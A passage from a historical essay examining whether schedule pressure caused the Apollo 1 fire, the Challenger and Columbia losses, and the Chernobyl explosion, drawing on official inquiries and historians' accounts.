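NASA had known for more than a year that North American was struggling. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, took a team to its California plant to examine its work on the capsule and the second stage of the Saturn V, because the company kept failing to make the progress Apollo needed. The team found welding and insulation faults in the rocket stage, and corrosion and tank failures in the spacecraft. Phillips sent the company's president a severe critique on 19 December. He had little confidence that North American would meet its schedule or performance commitments, although after another visit in April 1966 he thought it was moving in the right direction.

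NASA sent inspectors to North American's factory because the company had missed deadlines, and they found technical faults as well as delays. This supports the argument that deadlines discipline a project, since without a schedule NASA might have taken longer to notice the faults. But Phillips also wanted the company to catch up, and it delivered the capsule eight months later with many changes still to make.

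NASA told the Senate that the problems the review had found did not lead to the fire. Two Republican senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were less sure. They did not claim to have shown a causal connection, but they pointed out that nobody had identified the exact source of ignition and that the Apollo 1 capsule had been on the production line during Phillips's visit. Senator Walter Mondale was angrier that NASA had not told Congress about the review, and he accused its officials of trying to mislead the committee when he asked about it after the fire.

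If Congress had known of the trouble in 1966, it could have decided whether the date was still reasonable. Seamans recalls that Webb regularly told congressional committees that even a small budget cut would prevent a landing within the decade. The deadline helped Webb protect the programme's money, some of which paid for tests, but it also gave NASA a reason not to publicise bad news.

### The Senate's argument over the date

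The committee wanted to keep the goal. In its report, it called the target date "essential to efficient management" and argued that without a schedule the programme would need ever more time and money. The date helped managers plan and kept the organisation vigorous. The committee thought a landing after 1969 would be regrettable, but it said that safety must come first, even at the expense of target dates. It found no fault with the delays since the fire.

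Brooke and Percy supported the report but added their own views on the date. They agreed that scheduled goals were useful, but said this one was "more incentive than directive" and that NASA must under no circumstances treat 1969 as immutable. A landing in the next decade would "in no way be a political or technical disaster", they wrote, if the delay made the flights safer or avoided excessive costs.

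These positions differ less than they seem to. Everyone who signed the report accepted that NASA could miss the date for safety. Brooke and Percy also told NASA's managers that missing it would do them little harm. That assurance would make a delay easier to accept, but two senators could not promise that the rest of Congress, the White House or the newspapers would be as forgiving.

### Testing the whole rocket at once

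NASA had made its biggest decision to save time more than three years before the fire. In September 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, had two experienced engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, examine the programme independently. They concluded that NASA was unlikely to reach the Moon within the decade "with acceptable risk" and would probably make its first attempt in late 1971. According to some accounts, Seamans asked for their briefing material to be destroyed.

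A month later Mueller introduced all-up testing. Rocket engineers usually flew the bottom stage first, with dummy stages on top, and then added one live stage at a time. Mueller wanted every stage to be live on the Saturn V's first flight, with a complete spacecraft on top. He regarded tests of incomplete rockets as dead ends, because no astronaut would ever fly on one.

In all-up testing, if the bottom stage fails, it destroys everything above it, and engineers learn nothing about the upper stages. But over three flights of a three-stage rocket, the top stage can fire three times if the lower stages work, compared with only once in step-by-step testing. These test flights carried no crew, so the immediate danger was to hardware and the schedule.

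Staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center, where Wernher von Braun's team was developing the rocket, were "incredulous" at the idea of all-up testing, Logsdon writes, but given the pressure to land by 1969, they could not produce a compelling argument against it. Von Braun replied that there was no fundamental reason not to do it, but he wanted clear alternatives to fall back on. He later said that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without all-up testing.

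The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 and met all its objectives. On the second flight, on 4 April 1968, each of the three stages had a separate failure. Engineers worked out the causes, and NASA planned to put three astronauts on the next flight, although its November 1967 schedule had included a third uncrewed flight.

The decision to put a crew on Apollo 8 resembles the one on Soyuz 1, when Soviet managers put a cosmonaut on the next ship after a failed test. All-up testing had not itself endangered anyone. The greater risk came from flying a crew on the Saturn V after only two flights, one of them badly flawed. NASA had diagnosed the faults it knew about, but two flights were too few to show what else might go wrong.

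### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

The next Saturn V was due to carry the capsule and the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, into Earth orbit for a test at the end of 1968. By August, problems with the lunar module seemed likely to delay the flight to February or March. George Low, who had taken over from Shea, proposed sending the capsule to the Moon without it. Logsdon judged that otherwise the chance of landing by the end of 1969 would have become remote.

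Low won over the main Apollo managers within a day, on 9 August. Webb was shocked by the plan but soon saw its logic. He and Mueller let preparations begin on condition that NASA would not commit to the plan until Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned capsule, had succeeded in Earth orbit.

Apollo 7 met all its objectives in October. Mueller still had doubts about sending Apollo 8 to the Moon, and in November he warned the head of the Houston centre of "grave risks to the program as a whole". He thought the technical risks were probably acceptable, but he feared that if the crew died, the public might think NASA had gambled with their lives for propaganda. He also worried that enthusiasm for the flight had silenced people with justified concerns, and he argued against the flight at the final reviews. Thomas Paine, who was running NASA after Webb's resignation, approved it on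 11 November.

Apollo 8 took off on 21 December, spent 20 hours in orbit around the Moon and landed safely on 27 December. One success is weak evidence that the risk was reasonable. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same explosion would almost certainly have killed its crew.

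In hindsight, NASA could probably have met the deadline without taking this risk. The lunar module first flew with a crew in March 1969, and the next two missions followed at intervals of eight to eleven weeks. Replacing Apollo 8 with an extra mission in that sequence would have moved the landing from July to about September or October. But nobody could have known in August 1968 that every flight would go well. Flying Apollo 8 let NASA use months when the lunar module was not ready, which left more slack for later problems.

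The race may have been another reason to go. In April 1968 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might try to send cosmonauts around the Moon in late 1968, or more probably in 1969. Logsdon thinks NASA's managers must have had this in mind, but finds little direct evidence that it influenced them. Without the race or the deadline, NASA would probably have waited for the lunar module.

### How NASA still met the goal

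No American flew in space for 20½ months after the fire. North American redesigned the capsule with a hatch that opened quickly and outwards, and NASA severely restricted flammable materials. The cabin now held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while crews were on the launch pad. NASA also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for the flights, a separation broadly in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

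The first crewed flight slipped by almost 20 months, much more than the landing did. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (Compton, 1989), a NASA history of the lunar missions, gives the launch schedules from before and after the fire. The table combines these schedules with estimates that Logsdon reports.

| When and by whom | Expected first landing | Slack before the end of 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962, Webb | Late 1967 | About two years |
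| September 1963, Disher and Tischler | Late 1971 | None: about two years late |
| December 1966, NASA's internal schedule | August to November 1968 | 13 to 16 months |
| Late 1966, Apollo managers in public | Second half of 1969 at the earliest | Six months or less |
| May 1967, first full schedule after the fire | Last quarter of 1968 | 12 to 15 months |
| August 1968, Low | July 1969 | Almost six months |

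The landing was eight to eleven months late by the internal schedule, but not by what managers were saying in public. The internal dates were probably too optimistic, because the Saturn V had not yet flown and the lunar module was overweight and well behind schedule. Engineers could keep working on both while others rebuilt the capsule. Mueller later told Congress that the fire had delayed the first crewed flight by 18 months, but that the rest of the programme had made progress in the meantime.

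NASA also needed fewer flights than it had feared. In November 1967 it thought a landing possible on the ninth Saturn V, or perhaps a later one, but Apollo 11 used the sixth. Mueller suggested saving one more flight by landing on Apollo 10 in May 1969, on the grounds that fewer flights would mean less risk. But the lunar module for that mission was too heavy to land, and the crew and the managers in Houston wanted a full rehearsal. They had time for one because the deadline was still seven months away.

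Historians disagree about how the deadline affected safety. The Smithsonian magazine article blames the fire on the belief that a hazard must be harmless if it has not yet hurt anyone, and claims that pressure to meet Kennedy's deadline had skewed almost everyone's thinking. Mueller's statement to Congress that Mercury and Gemini had shown a cabin fire to be a remote possibility is good evidence of that belief. But Mueller was describing confidence based on past success, which NASA could have had without a deadline.

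Compton defends NASA, arguing that the programme strongly emphasised safe hardware and that no astronaut would have stayed if he had thought the agency was wilfully risking his life for propaganda. That is probably true, but it shows only what the astronauts believed. Frank Borman, who helped to investigate the fire and later commanded Apollo 8, said that before the fire he would not have worried about entering the capsule for the test.

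NASA kept accepting risks after it met the deadline. Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, was one of a few people who thought the agency should stop flying to the Moon after Apollo 11, because the flights were so dangerous and it had achieved its goal. NASA launched Apollo 12 that November during a thunderstorm. Lightning struck the spacecraft as it climbed, and for a moment it looked as if the crew would have to abort the mission.

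## Launch schedules before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Before the Challenger accident, NASA was trying to meet the flight rate it had committed to, and before the Columbia accident it was working towards a single date. Official inquiries found that both schedules had badly strained the programme. It is harder to show that either schedule determined how managers handled the fault that killed the crew.

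### The promise of 24 flights a year

On 4 July 1982, the day the shuttle's test flights ended, President Reagan announced that the programme's first priority was to make the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective". NASA had promoted the shuttle from the start as a routine and economical way to reach orbit, and it could be economical only if it flew often. One early plan was to launch every week. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA was aiming in 1985 for 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission concluded that nine had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15.

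NASA was very short of spare parts. By early 1986 it should have had 50,000 items in stock, enough for 12 flights a year, but suppliers had delivered only 32,000. Managers had put off buying parts to save money. Technicians therefore took parts from one shuttle to use in another, including 45 of the roughly 300 that Challenger needed for its last flight. For each swap, people had to work inside two shuttles, where they might accidentally damage something.

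Training and staffing were also under strain. NASA's two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that NASA would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew was not trained, which had never happened before. At the Kennedy Space Center, many contractor employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned lift-off.

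Politicians also used up some of the slack in the schedule. When NASA gave Congressman Bill Nelson a late seat on the flight before the Challenger accident, it had to move another passenger to Challenger. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, said his staff had complained about late changes, but that "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that their concerns carried little weight.

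The pace of launches mattered more directly than these shortages, which did not make the booster fail, because it left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found an eroded O-ring in a field joint, the type of joint that would fail on Challenger. This evidence came too late for the review, although one more eroded ring might not have changed anyone's mind.

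### Two planetary launches in May 1986

NASA also had a technical deadline that spring. In May it planned to launch Galileo to Jupiter and the European probe Ulysses, which would fly past Jupiter and then over the poles of the Sun. If NASA missed the launch window, it would have to wait about a year.

Both spacecraft needed Centaur, a booster rocket full of volatile, very cold propellant, carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. If the shuttle had to turn back during launch, the crew would have to dump the propellant overboard, and in early 1986 engineers were still unsure how well this would work. NASA had waived several safety requirements and was considering more waivers. It planned safety improvements for a later military version of Centaur but, because of the rush, did not approve them for the first two Centaurs. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to make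 these improvements.

This is fairly clear evidence of people accepting a hazard to meet a date set by planetary motion. However, the accident stopped the missions before the final safety review, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have approved them.

The window probably did little to hurry the launch on 28 January. NASA needed Challenger again in May, so a delay of several weeks would have caused trouble, but the schedule had room for a day or two.

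### The teleconference of 27 January

The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* explains that the boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition the pressure twisted the joint slightly open, and the rings had to close the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the first ring sealed too late, hot gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to work.

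On 27 January NASA called off the launch because of crosswinds. The forecast for the next morning's launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, had produced the worst leak past a first O-ring. Thiokol initially thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. In a longer teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

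Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the evidence that cold made the booster joints leak, because a booster had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He told the Rogers Commission he may have said that, under such a rule, "we may not be able to launch until next April".

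Mulloy's remark is the best evidence that the rate commitment affected the argument. NASA could have delayed this one launch until a warmer day, but a 53°F rule would have applied to every later launch too, and NASA could not easily lose part of each winter if it wanted 24 flights a year. Mulloy said that people had taken his words out of context and that he was asking whether the rule was logical. He may well have had sincere technical doubts and also worried about the schedule. He also said that only people at Kennedy seemed to have heard the remark. If so, it did not influence Thiokol's managers in Utah.

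Those managers asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended a launch. Lund later explained that they had been trying to prove the booster would fail, when they normally had to show it was ready. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". A company could feel that pressure before a launch on any date.

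Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to report the dispute to more senior managers. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, therefore approved the launch without knowing about the dispute. Aldrich did accept the risk of losing the boosters' parachutes, after Mulloy told him that night that rough seas would probably prevent NASA from recovering them.

NASA was still willing to delay for some dangers, as it had for crosswinds that same day. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F advice, and that he expected such a limit to be in the written launch criteria. A clear rule might have stopped the launch without any change to the schedule.

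### The State of the Union claim

Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of 28 January. He postponed it for a week after the accident, according to the National Archives' *President Ronald Reagan's State of the Union Message to Congress*. Challenger's crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and a rumour spread in Washington that the White House had pressed NASA to launch so that Reagan could mention her in his speech.

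The Los Angeles Times' *Hollings Demands White House Logs in Shuttle Inquiry* reported that Senator Ernest Hollings had demanded the telephone logs of nine presidential assistants. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* also called for examining the White House logs, but its only evidence was that NASA had launched in cold weather on the day of the speech.

The most relevant document is a NASA memorandum of 8 January, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster*. It proposed that Reagan say in his speech that a teacher was orbiting the Earth as he spoke. The columnist believed the White House's denial but argued that NASA had put pressure on itself. The memorandum shows that someone at NASA wanted the publicity, but it is not evidence that the White House asked for a launch or that the people arguing about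 O-rings had the speech in mind.

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision to launch Challenger "without any outside intervention or pressure". It questioned everyone with a key role in the decision, and all swore that there had been no outside pressure. Its investigators found no plan for a live link between the crew and the State of the Union address, and NASA did not schedule such calls during the first 48 hours of a flight.

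The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Hollings criticised the commission's chairman, William Rogers, for not pursuing the rumour more aggressively. His criticism was reasonable, because the witnesses had reasons to deny any pressure and Reagan had appointed the commission. The lack of a live link is also weak evidence against the rumour, since the president could have mentioned McAuliffe without speaking to her.

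The events of 27 January are better evidence against the claim. To press for a launch, the White House would presumably have called senior NASA officials, but the dispute over the O-rings never reached them. Thiokol first suggested an afternoon launch, which would still have put McAuliffe in orbit before the evening speech. The speech might have mattered more once Thiokol insisted on at least 53°F, which could have meant waiting another day, but there is no evidence that anyone mentioned the speech.

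### Normalization of deviance

A manager who launches with a known fault may be gambling, or may no longer think the fault is dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan favoured the second explanation for Challenger and called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known anomaly as normal because it has done no harm before. On this view, the schedule influenced many small judgements over several years, and nobody knowingly risked seven lives to keep to it. The idea resembles Rasmussen's drift, but it concerns a single fault that people had recorded and discussed.

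Much of the testimony supports her. Engineers had first seen gas leak past an O-ring in 1981, and the shuttle had returned safely every time. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, but Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it did not appear in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich. Marshall's managers believed they had an ample margin. Thiokol had cut large pieces out of some rings in tests and found they still sealed. Even Boisjoly had accepted flying with the joint under the conditions of earlier launches.

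Other evidence fits normalization less well, because concern about the O-rings was growing in 1985, when normalization should have reduced it. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint that July, Thiokol and Marshall had a joint group testing the seals, and Marshall set out to buy new casings to try different joint designs. This looks more like a decision to keep flying while engineers worked on a known fault, which is closer to a rational trade-off.

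The cold is another difficulty for Vaughan's explanation. People can get used to something they have seen many times, but no shuttle had launched at such a low temperature, as the engineers pointed out. Normalization may better explain why NASA kept flying throughout 1985 than why it decided on 27 January to launch.

Evidence that would count against the theory is also hard to find. Mulloy's repeated waivers of the launch constraint could mean that he had stopped worrying about the fault, or that he knowingly accepted the danger each time. Experiments on near misses can test the psychology more directly.

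Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, thought that the launch schedule encouraged normalization. He argued that engineers often cannot work fast enough to meet strict safety criteria and keep to a reasonable schedule. People then use seemingly logical arguments to relax the criteria so that they can certify flights in time. If he was right, schedule pressure and normalization are parts of the same explanation.

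After Challenger, NASA stopped launching commercial satellites and averaged about six shuttle flights a year. Its managers still came to accept another fault that the design was supposed to prevent, which suggests that faults can come to seem normal even without a schedule as ambitious as the one in 1985.

### Foam from the fuel tank

The shuttle's original design rules did not allow any foam insulation from the external fuel tank to break off and hit the spacecraft. Foam came off anyway on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which there were pictures, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near the front of the tank that shed pieces on about one flight in ten.

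Engineers at first considered foam strikes dangerous. By the early 1990s NASA mostly treated them as a maintenance problem and repaired the damaged tiles before the next flight. In 1992 a piece of foam from the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage the shuttle had ever had. Two days before the next launch, one NASA office closed the matter by declaring it an "accepted flight risk". The board described this history using Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", and had invited her to speak at one of its hearings. Most of the normalization took place before NASA set the date that the board criticised.

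### The target of 19 February 2004

In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could manage the project. It adopted a plan focused on launching Node 2, a section that would complete the core of the American part of the station. Sean O'Keefe had proposed the plan as deputy director of the White House budget office, and he then became NASA's administrator with the job of carrying it out.

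Managers limited station flights to four a year to save money and rearranged the order of the missions, which put the launch of Node 2 on 19 February 2004. They did not choose the exact day for political reasons. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed that they could get a delay if they needed one. It became a political deadline when NASA's credibility came to depend on it. If the agency missed the date, it risked losing support for any later expansion of the station.

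Programme managers briefed O'Keefe every month on how many days of slack remained before the 19 February deadline, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. One employee told the board that the deadline "just seemed like an arbitrary date" to many people.

In the summer of 2002 NASA grounded the whole fleet after finding faults during maintenance. The board thought the agency had handled those faults well, so the deadline had not stopped people from dealing with a danger they took seriously. But the repairs took time and the deadline did not move, so by December there was no slack left. The programme then estimated that the most probable launch date was between 19 March and 19 April. Managers responded by reducing some tests, scheduling work over the holidays and adding a third shift.

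Because the final date was fixed and ten flights remained, NASA had in effect also committed to a launch rate. The table compares the two schedules.

| | Before Challenger | Before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 24 flights a year by 1990 | Node 2 in orbit by 19 February 2004 |
| Flights planned | 15 in 1986 | 10 in less than 16 months |
| If one flight slipped | Others could go first, though replanning took work | Later station flights often had to wait |
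| What NASA stood to lose | Customers, and its claim to routine, economical flights | Support for expanding the station |
| Work that suffered | Spare parts, crew training, analysis of earlier flights | Some tests, and renewal of flight controllers' certificates |

The planned launch rate in 2003 was lower than in 1985, at about seven and a half flights a year compared with nine. But NASA had fewer shuttles available for the International Space Station and had to fly those missions in a set order, so a single delay had greater consequences than it had before Challenger.

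### The foam strike of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off the ramp during a launch of Atlantis and struck one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had given that classification to every earlier loss of ramp foam they knew about, but this time they refused. They asked the fuel tank's managers to find the cause by 5 December, although the next flight was due on 10 November. They later postponed the December deadline until after Columbia's mission.

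At the review for the November flight, managers formally accepted the foam as a risk. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the same area would not lose foam, but its calculation left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about, and the true figure was nearer 90 per cent. The managers had badly underestimated how often foam came off and probably did not understand what it could do to a wing.

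The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the 2004 date for Node 2 had influenced the decision, along with years of harmless foam strikes. The timing supports this, because managers broke with their usual practice just as the slack in the schedule was disappearing. But managers would have been under pressure to avoid a delay even without that date, because the November flight was due to bring home a station crew who would exceed the agreed limit of 180 days in space if the flight slipped beyond early December.

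Putting the October strike in the stricter category might not have saved Columbia, since managers had used that category in 1992 and still found a way to fly on time. But it might have led them to take the next strike more seriously.

### Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. The flight was a research mission and was not going to the station, but NASA needed Columbia back on time because managers had decided to modify it straight afterwards for a station flight later that year.

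Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but NASA's senior managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked mainly what the foam strike meant for the next launch. On 21 January she wrote that the argument for flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is", although she had not questioned it at the review. The hole in the wing let in hot gas during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up.

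The board concluded that managers were more concerned about the schedule than about the danger to Columbia. The managers firmly believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and that nothing could be done if it had, so they might have declined the pictures even with months of slack. The board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. Senior NASA officials denied undue pressure, but the board found the workforce more convincing. One worker said that people did not want the schedule to affect their decisions, but that subconsciously it probably did.

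## Soviet plan deadlines and the early commissioning of hazardous plants

The Soviet plan gave every factory monthly and quarterly deadlines, and a more important one on 31 December. Few of these dates were publicised, but people's pay depended on them. They led to storming (in Russian, *shturmovshchina*), a rush of work at the end of each plan period. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 had entered service in the last days of 1983 with a safety test still to do, and the operators were trying to carry out that test when it exploded. The disaster is often connected with the plan deadlines for this reason, but the plant would probably have started without the test on any date, and the reactor's worst faults were older than the 1983 plan.

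### Storming

Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) describes storming, the rush to meet a plan target at the end of the period. Berliner, an economist, drew largely on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet firms. Managers earned a bonus for meeting the target but usually nothing for coming close. If they beat it by a wide margin, they could expect a higher target next time, so they had little reason to build up a lead. Supplies often came late, partly because the suppliers were storming too.

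Suppose a factory must build 100 tractors in 25 working days, an average of four a day. If a shortage of castings holds it to two a day for the first 15 days, it must build the remaining 70 in ten days, at seven a day. Overtime provides some of the extra output, and the rest may come from postponing maintenance and inspecting the tractors less carefully. The next month begins with tired workers, neglected machines and empty storerooms, so output is low again.

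Losing a plan bonus is a one-time penalty, like S in the worked model, so the temptation to cut corners should be greatest in the last days of the plan period and much weaker after the deadline.

Storming very plausibly caused accidents, but this is hard to check because the Soviet government published so little about them. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, ruled in April 1985 that newspapers and broadcasters should not report harm from the power industry to workers, residents or the environment.

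### Building Chernobyl to the plan

The government's plan of September 1966 called for 1,000 megawatts (MW) of nuclear capacity at the site in 1974 and another 1,000 in 1975. The builders soon fell behind. Baranovska's *З історії будівництва Чорнобильської АЕС* (1994) ("From the history of building the Chernobyl nuclear plant") includes an archived decree of April 1972 in which Ukraine's party leaders and government complained about progress. The builders had completed 82 per cent of the work planned for 1971 and only 61 per cent of that planned for the first quarter of 1972. The low first-quarter figure fits the storming pattern, but the 1972 plan also required twice as much work as the builders had done in 1971, so they would probably have fallen short anyway.

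The decree also describes the shortages that make storming likely. The site was short of materials, transport and machinery for the year's work, and many drawings were late. People without specialist training held more than 30 per cent of the engineering posts. The leaders criticised the low engineering standard of the work but also ordered the builders to keep to the government's dates.

The builders did not keep to the plan deadlines. Chornobyl NPP's *Stages of a construction*, the plant's own timeline, dates the commissioning of the second unit to January 1979, at least three years late. Such delays were apparently common. In April 1983 Grigori Medvedev, a nuclear engineer, wrote an article about what he called "creeping planning", in which officials missed a nuclear plant's start date, set a new one and punished nobody. He recalls in a memoir, which appears online as Military Review's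 *Chernobyl notebook. Part 2*, that a newspaper rejected the article. If he was right, many officials could miss a plan date with little harm to their careers, though their workers might still lose a bonus.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, also had informers at the site to check building materials and drawings, and it repeatedly warned the party leadership that a catastrophe was possible, according to *Чорнобильське досьє КҐБ* (2020) ("The KGB's Chernobyl dossier"), a collection of 229 documents. WISE International summarises a KGB report from early 1979 that found departures from the design and violations of construction methods in the second unit. Another, from 1984, listed deficiencies in the third and fourth units and poor equipment from Yugoslav suppliers.

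The KGB documents' editors advise checking them against other sources, because each author had his own tasks and interests. The 1972 decree gives them some independent support, since it also reported poor work. But shortages and untrained staff could have caused these defects even without a deadline, and little evidence suggests that poor construction caused the 1986 explosion.

### Signing for an unfinished plant

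A new plant counted towards the plan once an acceptance commission had signed a document declaring it ready for use. Its members typically came from the builders, the designers, the future operator and the state inspectorates. The builders and their ministry wanted the document signed before the end of the year. The operator had more reason to object, because it would have to run the plant with whatever faults remained, but its staff could lose money if acceptance was delayed.

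Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist who had emigrated to Britain, explained that people commonly declared industrial projects ready on the understanding that they would solve remaining problems as soon as possible. WISE International, which reports his account, adds that if nobody had signed off Chernobyl's fourth unit by 31 December 1983, thousands of employees would have missed bonuses of up to three months' salary.

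This practice made it possible to meet a deadline on paper. The multitask theory would predict this, because officials in Moscow could easily count new megawatts but not unfinished tests. A false declaration can endanger people if the plant runs before the work is done.

Independent inspectors might have prevented this, but the nuclear industry had none. The best account of the plant's technical history is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. The commission noted that until 1984 the committee supervising nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry of Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was also responsible for the reactor's design, so when unit 4 started up, its designers and its nuclear safety inspectors answered to the same minister.

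### The start-up of unit 4

Workers loaded the first fuel into unit 4 on 25 November 1983. The reactor achieved a chain reaction the next day and first supplied electricity between 20 and 22 December, depending on the source. WISE International points out that each branch of Soviet employment had its own day of public praise and extra bonuses. The day for power workers fell in the second half of December, so the staff may have had that day in mind as well as the end of the plan year.

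Kursk 3, a reactor of the same type in Russia, also started up in 1983 but had several more months before the year ended. The table compares the two using dates from the World Nuclear Association, with those for Kursk 3 taken from its *Kursk 3* page.

| | Kursk 3 | Chernobyl 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | 9 August 1983 | 26 November 1983 |
| First electricity to the grid | 17 October 1983 | 22 December 1983 |
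| Days between the two | 69 | 26 |
| Commercial operation | 30 March 1984 | 26 March 1984 |
| Days from first electricity to commercial operation | 165 | 95 |

The Chernobyl team took little more than a third as long as the Kursk team to get from a chain reaction to electricity, which suggests that it was hurrying to finish before the new year. It may also have been quicker because it had already started three reactors at the same plant. It was still faster than the Kursk team in the new year, after the annual deadline had passed. Both reactors entered commercial operation in the last week of a quarter, which would fit quarterly targets, but two reactors are too few to establish a pattern.

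Andronik Petrosyants, who headed the state committee for atomic energy, listed both reactors among the new capacity for 1983 in *Быстрые темпы развития ядерной энергетики* (1984) ("The rapid growth of nuclear power"), along with the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. A reactor could evidently count towards a year's new capacity well before it entered commercial operation.

The claim that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed for unit 4 on 31 December is harder to verify. WISE International reports that, according to the judgment in his 1987 trial, he signed a document that day declaring all the tests successful. The account is second-hand, and the group makes at least one obvious mistake about the same period. It writes that staff celebrated their first million kilowatt-hours in March 1984, but a 1,000 MW reactor produces that much in an hour.

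The court may also have found it convenient to blame the director instead of the ministries above him. It sentenced Bryukhanov and two of his aides to ten years in labour camps and gave three other officials shorter terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps*, the judge spoke of 71 safety violations at the plant over several years, 27 of them unreported. Still, a signature on the last day of the plan year is entirely plausible, though it would not have started the reactor, which had already been running for five weeks.

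### The missing turbine test

The evidence that a test was missing is much better. If a large pipe burst and the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps would have no power until the emergency diesel generators started. The designers wanted to cover this gap with electricity from the turbine, which would still be spinning as it slowed down. Shteynberg's commission found that unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without a test of this "rundown" supply, although the start-up programme should have included one.

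The people responsible knew that the method did not yet work. Engineers had tried it on unit 3 in 1982, with representatives of the plant's designers, and found that the slowing turbine could not supply adequate current for long enough. Starting unit 4 without this protection was therefore an accepted hazard.

The year-end deadline is a poor explanation for the decision to start unit 4 without this protection. Unit 3 had been running without it since December 1981, and the commission found that other plants in the series lacked it too. Engineers tested improved equipment in 1984 and 1985 and were still testing in 1986. Waiting for a successful test would have delayed unit 4 by more than two years, and the authorities would have been unlikely to agree to that even if the plant had been due to open mid-year.

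However, leaving the test until later made it much more dangerous. Water in this type of reactor absorbs neutrons, and it absorbs fewer as it boils away. With the fresh fuel and extra absorbers of a new reactor, losing all the water would have slowed the chain reaction. After the fuel had been in use for a long time and workers had removed most of the absorbers, the same loss would have added four to five times as much reactivity as it takes for the reaction to run out of control. Unit 4's fuel was fresh in December 1983, but much of it was well used by April 1986.

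The same test would therefore have been far less likely to destroy the reactor in 1983. But it would probably have failed, as it had on unit 3, and the engineers would have repeated it later with better equipment and older fuel. An early test would have prevented the disaster only if it had succeeded, or if the engineers had given up on it after it failed.

### The flaw in the control rods

The start-up measurements also revealed a fault in the reactor's shutdown system. Operators slow a chain reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. In this reactor, each main control rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. When the rod was fully raised, about 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons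 than water, so lowering a fully raised rod could at first speed up the reaction.

Engineers measured this effect at Ignalina 1 and Chernobyl 4 in November and December 1983. The institute that designed the reactor described it in a letter on 2 February 1984, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. The mailing list included a department head at the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, and the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants, so Bryukhanov was an intended recipient. The letterhead and signature are the design institute's, although the website's introduction says that operators at Ignalina wrote the letter.

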